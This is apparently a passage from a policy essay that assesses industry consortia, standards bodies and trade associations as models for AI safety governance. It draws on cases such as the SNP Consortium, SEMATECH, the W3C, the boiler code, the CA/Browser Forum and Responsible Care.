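The strongest evidence supports having monitors who answer to the users of a resource, as two forests in Nepal illustrate. In one, the villagers hired guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In the other, local authorities paid the guards and the villagers had no such role, and by the end of the study people were taking too much timber. Companies that share a resource might do well to hire, pay and supervise their own monitors too. But monitors who answer only to the companies could be too lenient when the harm falls mainly on outsiders, as it might with a dangerous AI model.

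The figures don't prove that the principles cause success. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India which found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forest was already in bad shape. Researchers who know Ostrom's theory may also be inclined to find her principles in successful cases. Cox and colleagues ran a related check and found no significant difference between studies that set out to evaluate the principles and those that mentioned them only implicitly. Since they tested each principle separately, their figures don't show how well all eight work together.

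Scale is a more serious limit on applying the principles to companies. The cases were communities that managed forests, fisheries, pastures or irrigation systems. Cox and colleagues did not analyse large systems and were unsure whether the principles would work in them, though they thought several plausibly would, including proportional costs and benefits. They also expected public goods to need different arrangements from common-pool resources. Much of what an AI consortium would supply, such as published safety research, is a public good.

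### The SNP Consortium

Consortia of companies in new technologies offer a closer comparison, and one of the clearest successes was in genetics. In April 1999 ten competing drug companies, including Pfizer, Novartis and Bayer, joined the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, to pay for a map of single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs) and give it away. A SNP is a place in the genome where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter. Researchers use SNP maps to look for genes that affect disease or a patient's response to a drug.

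The companies had good commercial reasons to work together. Genset, a French firm, said it would finish a map of 60,000 SNPs by the end of that year, and the trade publication BioWorld described the drug companies as nervous about Genset's success. Progress Educational Trust's *Consortium to map SNPs for clinical application* explained that free publication was meant to prevent smaller companies from patenting the same genes and restricting research, and that the drug companies did not want to pay access fees for private maps. They still hoped to patent drugs they discovered using the shared map. According to Russo's *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, each company could contribute a few million dollars to a joint effort or spend tens of millions slowly gathering the data alone.

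The SNP Consortium's *Program Summary* (1999) set out a two-year budget of $44 million. Each company promised $3 million and the Wellcome Trust $14 million. Members decided by majority vote and could withdraw only if the project underperformed. The consortium paid university and charity laboratories to do the work, set them quarterly targets, and could move work away from a laboratory that fell behind.

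Members got no early access to the data. The consortium withheld each SNP until the laboratories had mapped it, because an unmapped SNP might have helped an outsider get a patent. Meanwhile, it filed provisional patent applications to establish the date of discovery. It planned to convert these into statutory invention registrations, a now-abolished type of American filing that put an invention on record without giving anyone a monopoly.

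The main public database held about 4,000 SNPs when the project began, according to Bioprocess Online (1999). The consortium aimed to identify 300,000 and map at least half of them, and it far exceeded that target. BioWorld later credited it with more than 1.4 million. That figure somewhat overstates its contribution, because the map of 1.4 million SNPs published in 2001 also drew on the Human Genome Project's sequencing.

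Any drug company could have stayed out and received the same map on the same day for free. Merck and Eli Lilly, for example, were not among the founders. The ten that joined probably did so because the cost was small for them and capped, while waiting might have left the field to Genset. The Wellcome Trust's offer to pay almost a third of the cost also helped to attract them. The conditions were unusually favourable, because the members wanted the same product, needed it only once, and did not have to change how they ran their own businesses.

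### SEMATECH

SEMATECH is a more ambiguous case. Its 14 founders wanted to improve their manufacturing technology because Japanese competitors had been gaining market share rapidly. The US Department of Defense paid nearly half of its budget of about $200 million a year. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). These limits burdened small firms heavily and favoured the largest.

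SEMATECH's early rules gave companies a strong incentive to join by reserving benefits for members. Equipment makers that developed machines with SEMATECH's help could not sell them to non-members for a year, and members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's knowledge for two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected fiercely to the sales ban, and SEMATECH suspended it in 1991. Members kept the right to buy the new machines six to nine months before others could. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had moved from developing manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment makers.

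Irwin and Klenow tested two accounts of what the semiconductor consortium Sematech did for its members. Members' total research spending should have risen if Sematech committed them to research that would also benefit their rivals, and fallen if it let them share results that each would otherwise have produced separately. They compared research spending as a share of sales in members and non-members, using data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 firms, including six of the 14 members.

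They estimated that membership reduced this share by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points, or roughly $300 million a year for the members in the sample. They regarded the cut as efficient, because firms were getting the same knowledge for less. But they concluded that such savings gave firms enough reason to cooperate on their own and did not justify a government subsidy. If they are right, SEMATECH is weak support for Huang and Siddarth's historical claim, because it saved its members money instead of imposing a burden on them.

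Flamm and Wang found serious problems with this estimate. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Two sets of results had been printed under each other's headings, and one coefficient published as −1.04 should have been about −0.01. Flamm and Wang corrected what they could, added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but their own estimates were too imprecise to settle the matter. They thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

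They also denied that a fall in spending would show what kind of research SEMATECH did. Joint research can make a company's own projects more attractive. Suppose two companies each need the same three preliminary studies before they can start on their own products. If they split the cost of the studies, products that neither could afford to develop may become profitable, so sharing may raise their total spending. New firms may also enter the industry to benefit from the savings.

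Opinions of SEMATECH's wider value differed just as much. Reason's *Dram Scam* (1992) used its record to argue against public funding of commercial technology. Others credited SEMATECH with the American chip industry's recovery. But Irwin and Klenow pointed out that the dollar had fallen at about the same time, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors.

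The best evidence in SEMATECH's favour is that its members kept paying after the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than they had before, as Flamm and Wang report. They evidently thought the research was worth the money. It is less clear whether they would have founded SEMATECH without the government, or kept it going through its first few years, when its aims changed repeatedly.

### The International Gene Synthesis Consortium

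The International Gene Synthesis Consortium asks its members for restraint, which makes it more relevant to AI safety than the other two. Its members manufacture DNA to order. A customer could try to order the genes of a dangerous virus, so members compare each ordered gene with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and investigate or refuse suspicious orders. Screening costs money and can delay a sale, while most of the benefit goes to the public. A company that doesn't screen can therefore undercut competitors that do.

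Five companies founded the consortium in 2009, after a dispute over how strict screening should be. A mostly German group of firms had drafted a code under which a human expert would examine suspicious matches. Two larger companies proposed a cheaper automated check, which drew criticism. Both then helped found the new consortium, whose protocol included expert review. Governments were also considering rules at the time, which gave the companies another motive to act.

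The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that the world is 80% protected. In the library example, four paying firms provide four tenths of the possible benefit whatever the others do. With DNA screening, a determined buyer needs only one careless supplier, so a small group of non-members can undo much of the members' work. The consortium has no power over those non-members, and the relative cost of screening rises for its members as DNA gets cheaper to make.

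Screening by the companies that do it is imperfect too. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 of which shipped them, including consortium members. Selling such fragments was legal, but the test suggests that membership alone is a poor guarantee of careful screening.

Governments have since moved, unevenly, towards making screening a legal duty. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, before the framework had taken full effect, an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it, but two months later the government's AI Action Plan again called for such a requirement. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed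 screening duties as part of its Biotech Act, and in early 2026 two American senators introduced a bill to require suppliers to screen.

Companies that already screen have a good reason to support such laws, which would impose the same costs on the competitors that undercut them.

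## Standards bodies

The gene synthesis companies' screening protocol is an example of a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, which a recognised body approves after reaching consensus. Roberts and Ziosi use this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* but mention a wider one that also covers rules from business consortia and open-source communities. The wider definition fits Huang and Siddarth's argument better because their main example, the W3C, counts as a business consortium.

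### Compatibility, safety and conduct

Track gauges, file formats and internet protocols are compatibility standards. A train can't run from one railway onto another, for example, if the gauges differ. A safety standard might specify how thick a boiler's wall must be. A conduct standard sets out how a company should behave, for example by checking who is ordering DNA.

Firms usually follow compatibility standards without enforcement because these standards solve coordination problems, but a firm can gain by ignoring safety and conduct standards. Roberts and Ziosi therefore say that compatibility standards need little outside encouragement, whereas standards meant to prevent harm typically need pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion.

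A list of successful standards bodies can easily mix those that set compatibility standards with those that set other kinds, such as safety standards. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) counted the entries in the 2006 catalogue of American National Standards and found that about 43% concerned compatibility. Much of the rest concerned safety and performance measurement.

Even compatibility standards can suffer from free riding, because the firms that send engineers to a committee pay for work that everyone can use. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence of this in the development of a standard for Ethernet, the usual technology for wired office networks.

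### From draft to standard

Engineering societies began writing voluntary standards through committees at the end of the 19th century (Yates and Murphy), and such committees have long produced most industrial standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has one of the most open procedures, which Simcoe (2010) describes in *Standard Setting Committees*.

Participants identify a problem and ask a steering group of about twenty people to approve a working group on it. Anyone may then post a draft. The working group discusses it mostly by email, but also at three meetings a year, while its authors revise it. A draft expires if they don't update it for six months. The chair judges, without a formal vote, whether the group has reached "rough consensus", meaning that well over half of the active participants, but not necessarily all, support the draft. The chair then issues a last call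 for comments within the group. The steering group reviews the text, issues a second last call to the whole IETF, and either publishes the draft as a Proposed Standard or sends it back. A Proposed Standard can advance to full Internet Standard once it has worked well in practice.

ISO relies more on ballots. Its members are national standards bodies, with one vote each. Experts on a technical committee write a draft, the national bodies comment, and the committee revises it. The draft passes if at least two thirds of the countries taking part in the committee vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years to decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it.

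People take part in the IETF as individuals, though their employers often pay for their time, so it is not strictly a consortium. Its record is good evidence of how committees reach agreement, but weaker evidence of whether companies will submit to a body they formed together.

### Committees and market races

Firms that want a common standard can form a committee, or one firm can launch a product and hope the others follow. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares these two methods in a simple model. Committees were more likely to reach a common choice but took longer, and they did better overall even after accounting for the delay.

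The two firms that disagree about file formats can illustrate why. Firm A gets a payoff of 3 if both firms choose format X and 2 if both choose Y. Firm B gets the reverse, and both get 0 if they choose different formats. Suppose each round without a decision reduces each firm's payoff by 0.1.

In a committee, each firm either insists on its own format or gives way, and they toss a coin if both give way at once. Farrell and Simcoe call this a war of attrition. In a market race, each firm either waits or launches its format, and it cannot undo a launch. If only one launches, the other follows. If both launch in the same round, their products remain incompatible.

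In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options. Each firm gives way in the committee about 10% of the time in any round, and launches in the race about 39% of the time.

| | Committee | Market race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the firms end up compatible | 100% | 76% |
| Average number of rounds | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Average net gain for each firm | 2.05 | 1.84 |

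The committee is slow because each firm hopes the other will give way first, but a firm that tires of waiting can always get at least 2 by conceding. A firm in the race has no such guarantee, since launching may cause a collision and waiting may achieve nothing. The committee therefore keeps its advantage in this game however much the firms lose with each round. However, the comparison covers only the two firms' gains, and users may suffer more from a late standard than the firms do.

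Farrell and Saloner found that a committee does better still if its members may also act on their own while the talks continue. This combination is common, because a company can send engineers to a committee and ship a product at the same time. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) showed that a neutral outsider with the power to break deadlocks can also improve the result, even without knowing which proposal is better.

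### Commercial stakes at the IETF

A committee can be expected to argue longer when its members have more to win or lose, and the IETF is a good place to test this. Researchers and government staff dominated it in its early years, but people from private-sector organisations made up about half of its participants in 1993 and over 80% by 2001. Simcoe's 2012 article linked a slowdown in the IETF's work between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts that this commercialisation created.

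In a 2010 manuscript, Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts from the IETF's public archives and analysed the 2,601 that had been revised at least once. He measured the time from each draft's first submission to its last revision. To estimate the commercial stakes, he calculated the share of email domains on each working group's mailing list that were commercial, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

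Groups with many commercial members might also have been working on harder technical problems, which would have slowed them anyway. Simcoe therefore compared standards with drafts that the IETF publishes for information or as experiments, without endorsing them. These drafts often come from the same working groups and go through the same review, but companies have much less reason to fight over them. If commercial participation delayed standards but not these drafts, conflict was the likely cause.

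That is roughly what he found. Standards took 774 days on average, and the unendorsed documents took 595. Each additional percentage point of commercial participation widened the gap by 7.8 days. Commercial participation grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight months of extra delay for a typical standard.

The figure fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents only within the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he allowed for the possibility that authors had moved contested drafts off the standards track. Over 30 points, the delay ranges from about five months to a year. It was concentrated in the technology closest to users' applications, where companies were launching new products, and was small or absent in the older protocols underneath.

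Some delay may be worthwhile, because a committee that argues for longer may choose a better design. Simcoe did not estimate how much the delays harmed users, and thought that the IETF might fairly claim to have managed a very difficult transition. His results lend some support to Huang and Siddarth's claim that an early start helps, since committees agreed sooner when their members had less to defend. But Farrell and Simcoe point out that early standards depend heavily on universities and government laboratories, because companies contribute little before they see a market.

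### The World Wide Web Consortium

Huang and Siddarth cite the W3C as an example of an early start. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, founded the consortium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 1994 with American and European public support. The timing was favourable because CERN, the physics laboratory where he had developed the web, had given up its rights to the basic software a year earlier, so no company controlled it. The W3C later adopted a policy requiring companies that help write its standards to license the necessary patents without royalties.

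But the early start did not prevent a standards war. Netscape released its browser two months after the W3C's founding, and Microsoft followed in 1995. Both added their own features to HTML, the language used to write web pages, without waiting for a committee. HTML 3.2, which the W3C published in January 1997, largely recorded what browsers already did.

The W3C then tried to replace HTML with XHTML 2, a stricter language that was not compatible with existing pages, so browser makers had little reason to support it. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead. The participants rejected the idea by 14 votes to 8. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed a separate body, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), to extend HTML anyway.

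Berners-Lee conceded in 2006 that the attempt to move everyone to the stricter language had not worked. The W3C took WHATWG's draft as its starting point in 2007 and gave up on XHTML 2 in 2009. The two bodies later published slightly different versions of HTML, and browser makers mainly followed WHATWG's. In May 2019 the two bodies agreed that the W3C would stop publishing its own version. WHATWG now maintains HTML under a steering group of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and the W3C reviews its work and can endorse it.

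This history counts against the claim about an early start. A body that began ten years later took over the W3C's best-known standard because its members made the browsers. The early start may still have helped keep the web free of royalties, and the W3C continues to develop CSS, the language that controls how pages look, with the browser makers on its committee. Nobody can observe how the web would have developed if the W3C had started later.

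The W3C did much worse when it attempted a conduct standard. In 2011 browser makers began to offer a "Do Not Track" setting, which sends websites a request not to track the user across the web. The W3C set up a working group to define how sites should respond, and privacy advocates and advertisers argued over this for years. Sites that honoured the request lost advertising revenue, and they could ignore it with almost no consequence. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work. Standards that let websites ask AI companies not to crawl them have a similar weakness.

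A later signal, Global Privacy Control, had more effect because California enforced it. A group of browser makers, publishers and privacy advocates launched the signal in 2020, and California's privacy rules treat it as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things.

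Legal backing doesn't guarantee compliance. Several governments have written the W3C's guidelines on accessibility for disabled people into their rules. In 2025 the non-profit WebAIM tested the home pages of a million popular websites and detected breaches of the guidelines on 94.8% of them. Many of those sites had no legal duty to comply, but the figure suggests that a conduct standard achieves little where nobody checks compliance.

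### The boiler code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a safety standard that gained the force of law. In March 1881, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported that 170 boilers had exploded in the United States in the previous year, killing 259 people and injuring 555. These figures came from the records of the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* puts the number of explosions at 159.

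The first boiler rules were voluntary. A manufacturers' association adopted Hartford's specifications in 1889, according to a timeline from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. According to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), a manager at Hartford found no sign of carelessness and attributed the explosion to a defect that nobody could have discovered. If inspectors cannot find a defect in a finished boiler, manufacturers have to prevent it when they design and build the boiler.

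Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, after ASME helped overcome manufacturers' objections to "needless government interference", as J.F. Ahern puts it. A five-man board published the detailed rules in 1908 (ASME's *140 Years and Counting* describes the board's work). Ohio, where an explosion in Canton killed at least 15 people in 1910, wrote its own code, as did Michigan and other states. A boiler legal in one state might now be illegal in the next. The California Department of Industrial Relations describes this as difficult and expensive for manufacturers.

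ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a common boiler code. The committee included an insurance engineer and two professors as well as people from industry. It published the first edition in 1915, and states then began to adopt the code in place of their own rules. Conflicting state laws had by then given manufacturers a commercial reason to want a safety standard, since a single code would let them sell the same boiler everywhere.

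Boiler makers in the West still feared that a national code would let eastern firms dominate their market. After California adopted the code, the state's largest manufacturer built more boilers in three years than in the previous ten, at 30% lower cost, according to the same department. This is one firm's experience, and demand during the First World War may explain part of it.

The division of labour has lasted. More than 800 volunteer experts keep the code up to date, and governments enforce it. ASME says that 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of the code by law. It grew from 114 small pages in the first edition to more than 16,000 larger ones in 2001. Few legislatures could have kept up with that much technical detail. But the arrangement also gives volunteers some power over other people's businesses, and two of them abused it in the Hydrolevel case of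 the 1970s.

Deaths have fallen greatly. ACHR News' *Boiler accident reports* counted 127 deaths from boilers and pressure vessels in North America over the ten years to 2001, or just under 13 a year. That is about 0.04 deaths a year per million people, compared with about 5 per million Americans in 1880. The code does not explain all of the decline. Steel also improved, electric motors replaced steam engines in most factories, and insurers and states inspected more boilers. Two figures more than a century apart are not enough to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the code. Human error is now the main cause of accidents, and a construction code can do little to prevent it.

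### The CA/Browser Forum

In some industries a powerful company can enforce standards in place of the state. When someone visits an encrypted website, the browser checks a certificate, a digitally signed file that confirms the site's identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files, and each browser has a list of authorities that its maker trusts. Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for almost any website, so one careless authority endangers even the users of websites that chose a different one. But the authorities' customers are websites, which mostly want their certificates quickly and cheaply.

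Certificate authorities and browser makers formed the CA/Browser Forum in 2005. Its Baseline Requirements, which took effect in July 2012, include rules on how an authority must check that a customer controls a web address. A change needs the approval of two thirds of the authorities that vote and more than half of the browser makers that vote. The Forum cannot punish anyone, but each browser maker decides for itself which authorities to trust, and a certificate that a major browser rejects is nearly useless to a public website.

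| Authority | When browser makers acted | Main reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 2011 | An intruder issued hundreds of false certificates, and attackers used one to spy on Gmail users in Iran | It went bankrupt within weeks |
| WoSign and StartCom | 2016 | WoSign backdated certificates to avoid a ban on an old algorithm, and hid its purchase of StartCom | StartCom closed |
| Symantec | 2017 | It repeatedly failed to supervise partners that issued certificates in its name | It sold the business to DigiCert |
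| Entrust | 2024 | It repeatedly broke the rules and was slow to correct its mistakes | It sold its public certificate business to Sectigo |

DigiNotar collapsed before the Baseline Requirements took effect, so its case shows the power of the browser makers more than the value of the Forum. The Forum contributes a common set of rules, so authorities don't have to satisfy several conflicting ones. Browser makers also take longer to penalize a large authority. Google and Mozilla phased out Symantec's certificates over more than a year, because rejecting them all at once would have cut users off from many websites.

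The threat seems to have improved behaviour. In 2018 Deepak Kumar and colleagues ran automated checks on certificates and found that errors had become much rarer since 2012. Only 0.02% of certificates from 2017 broke a rule that their software could test. Much of this improvement came from a few large authorities that rarely made mistakes, while many small ones still made them regularly. Since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has also required authorities to record new certificates in public logs, which lets outsiders check whether they break the rules.

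Votes on how long certificates may last show how much the browser makers' power matters. A shorter life limits the damage from a stolen or wrongly issued certificate, but websites must then replace their certificates more often. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum from 825 days to about 13 months. Every browser maker that voted supported the proposal, but most certificate authorities opposed it, so it failed. A few months later Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject new certificates lasting more than 398 days. Google and Mozilla followed, and the authorities complied.

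In April 2025 the Forum voted on a proposal from Apple to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in stages, to 200 days in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. This time 25 authorities voted in favour, five abstained and none opposed it. All four browser makers that voted were also in favour. By then many websites could renew their certificates automatically, so shorter lifetimes were less of a burden. But the authorities had also seen in 2020 that the browser makers could impose a limit without them.

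This arrangement depends on the gatekeepers' judgement. Browser makers have some reason to protect their users, who can switch to another browser, but no equivalent body can remove a browser maker that behaves badly. Google is both a browser maker and a certificate authority. In 2024 the European Union limited browser makers' discretion by requiring them to recognise certain website certificates from authorities that EU governments supervise. Hundreds of security researchers had objected that this would make it harder to remove an unsafe authority.

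### What standards bodies can do for AI

Standards bodies have succeeded for different reasons. Web browsers and file formats gained from compatibility, states made the boiler code compulsory, and browser makers could shut out careless certificate authorities. AI companies have already agreed on some compatibility standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, with little difficulty. Safety standards would need either the force of law or someone able to shut out those who violate them.

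In a 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Oxford Internet Institute, Roberts and Ziosi examined what established standards bodies could contribute. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people who use them and members of competing organisations. Their test case was unfair bias in large language models.

The interviewees thought the established bodies had strong reputations with governments and industry, and procedures that people trusted. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had 45 participating countries and 25 observers, yet few companies were adopting its standards. OpenAI and several other AI developers were largely absent from the committees. Their products work without a standard on bias, whereas the companies that built the internet needed common protocols to connect their networks.

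Standards bodies are also slow. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, and a developer may have replaced the model that prompted it by the time the committee finishes. Faster procedures exist, but they involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to get their way. Participation is already lopsided. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five hours. Some companies also place experts on several national committees, which gives them influence over more than one country's vote.

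The experts disagreed about whether a technical committee should decide moral questions. One noted that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting hiring discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. This problem is probably worse for bias than for some other risks. People disagree deeply about what counts as fair treatment, but hardly anyone thinks an AI model should help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

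Roberts and Ziosi concluded that bodies such as ISO should concentrate on well-established issues, for instance how a company should organise its risk management. National AI safety institutes and industry consortia could write the detailed methods for testing new models, which need frequent revision. This division of labour seems sensible and resembles the one between state boiler laws and ASME's engineers, with an extra layer for the newest technical details. But a consortium's test is still voluntary unless somebody with power over the developers requires it.

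Nobody yet has the power over AI developers that browser makers have over certificate authorities. In some industries a few large customers can insist that suppliers get certified. Roberts and Ziosi point out that AI models have customers in almost every industry, so no small group of buyers has that much influence. The large cloud companies could refuse to host a model that failed a safety standard. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop models or have invested in companies that do, so they would be judging their own products and their competitors'.

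Law therefore looks like the most promising support, and AI companies have one of the boiler makers' reasons to accept it. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body under American leadership, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to "splinter". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) compared their position to companies' complaints about conflicting state AI laws in the United States. It recommended accepting the offer provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable.

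### International and European AI standards

The best-known international AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, including how to assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct problems. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation follows it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. Roberts and Ziosi describe the standard as an exception to the generally low uptake of AI standards. They think ISO does well with standards of this kind, which cover a company's procedures and do not need rewriting for each new model. Because the standard covers procedures, a certificate does not prove that any particular model is safe.

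European standards will have more legal weight. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the EU's AI Act. Companies will not have to follow them, but once the Commission has formally accepted the standards, a company that does will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. CEN and CENELEC will reuse some ISO and IEC standards but have judged others inadequate for this purpose, so European and international standards will differ in places.

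The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 the first of the main drafts, on quality management, went out for public comment. That month CEN and CENELEC also decided to speed up the most delayed standards. They assigned small groups of experts to finish the drafts, and allowed publication without a separate final vote if the national bodies had approved a draft at the comment stage. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

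The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because companies would not have had the standards in time. The EU has since delayed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

These standards mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, and the Act has separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models. The EU has so far relied on a code of practice for those duties. Independent experts drafted the code in under a year, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

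## Trade associations that set rules for their members

A trade association can make following its rules a condition of membership, whereas a standards body usually publishes a specification and lets each company decide whether to follow it. Most trade associations, however, exist mainly to lobby. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) traces the main American chemical association to 1872, when a handful of sulphuric acid producers formed it to protect members from harmful government regulation.

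The test of Huang and Siddarth's claim about commons problems is an association's rule-making, because lobbying requires little of members beyond their dues. Rule-making is also much rarer than lobbying. In a chapter on associations' environmental codes, Jennifer Nash observed that such codes had appeared only in industries that the public and the government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

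A trade association that both lobbies for an industry and sets its safety rules has a conflict of interest. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by the president, recommended that oil companies create an institute to inspect their own operations. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the commission argued that this body must be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's lobby, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. The API objected that one accident should not cast doubt on the whole industry, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. In 2011 the API set up a safety centre within its own organisation.

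### A reputation that rivals share

People judge whole industries by one company's accident. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. In industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

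King and Lenox call this shared reputation a "reputational" commons and distinguish it from a fishery. Overfishing reduces fishers' own future catch, so they have to take less. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging public trust, so its association can protect members by improving the industry's image, even if the pollution continues.

Weak rules also tend to attract the wrong members, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose membership costs a firm 2 and protects it from some complaints, lawsuits and inspections, because outsiders take membership as a sign of good behaviour. A dirty firm expects a lot of trouble, so it values this protection at 4, while a clean firm values it at only 1. If the rules require no real effort, the dirty firm gains 2 by joining and the clean firm would lose 1, so the association fills up with dirty firms.

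Now suppose the association makes every member clean up and checks that they have. This costs the dirty firm another 5 and the clean firm nothing. Membership also becomes a more reliable sign that a firm is clean, which makes it worth 2 more to both. The clean firm now gains 1 by joining, while the dirty firm would lose 1, so it stays out.

Strict rules therefore improve the members' reputation, but the dirty firm can still cause the next accident while outside the association and damage every firm's reputation. To protect the shared reputation, the association has to get that firm to join and clean up, which requires a selective incentive worth more than 1.

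Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes a second danger, moral hazard. Even a firm that was fairly clean when it joined may then make less effort, because membership protects it from some of the consequences.

### Responsible Care

Chemical companies in Canada launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, after the Bhopal disaster, and the American chemical industry's trade association adopted it a few years later. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities but not the results they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so in principle a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

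Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but King and Lenox found it never had. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian report, had already identified collective action problems in the programme and argued for a different approach to regulation.

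Outsiders found it hard to check on members. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 facilities with nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about one in ten of the facilities called, answered every question. When the group repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

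#### Pollution

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

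The firms that were members in 1990 were larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals than the rest, so they had more to lose from a bad reputation. They also polluted more than other firms of similar size in the same branch of the industry. This fits adverse selection, although King and Lenox did not find that dirtier firms rushed to join later. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

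From 1990 members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. These estimates are therefore only weak evidence that the programme made members worse, and they provide no evidence that it made them better. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, so members could truthfully report large reductions even if they had done no better than non-members.

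Firms chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the data don't show. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants, owned by 1,759 firms, from 1988 to 2001. They used factors that might lead a company to join without directly affecting the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join the programme, but that pressure doesn't directly change its plant in Louisiana.

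One study of a trade association estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with equivalent plants whose owners did not belong. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would offset nearly four years of that decline.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The method assumes that a company's work to reduce pollution at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to do the same at another, which is doubtful for a programme meant to spread good practice. In the draft, which covered fewer plants, air pollution per employee rose by 7–9%, and only in some versions of the calculation. Neither the draft nor the final paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

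#### Accidents

The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

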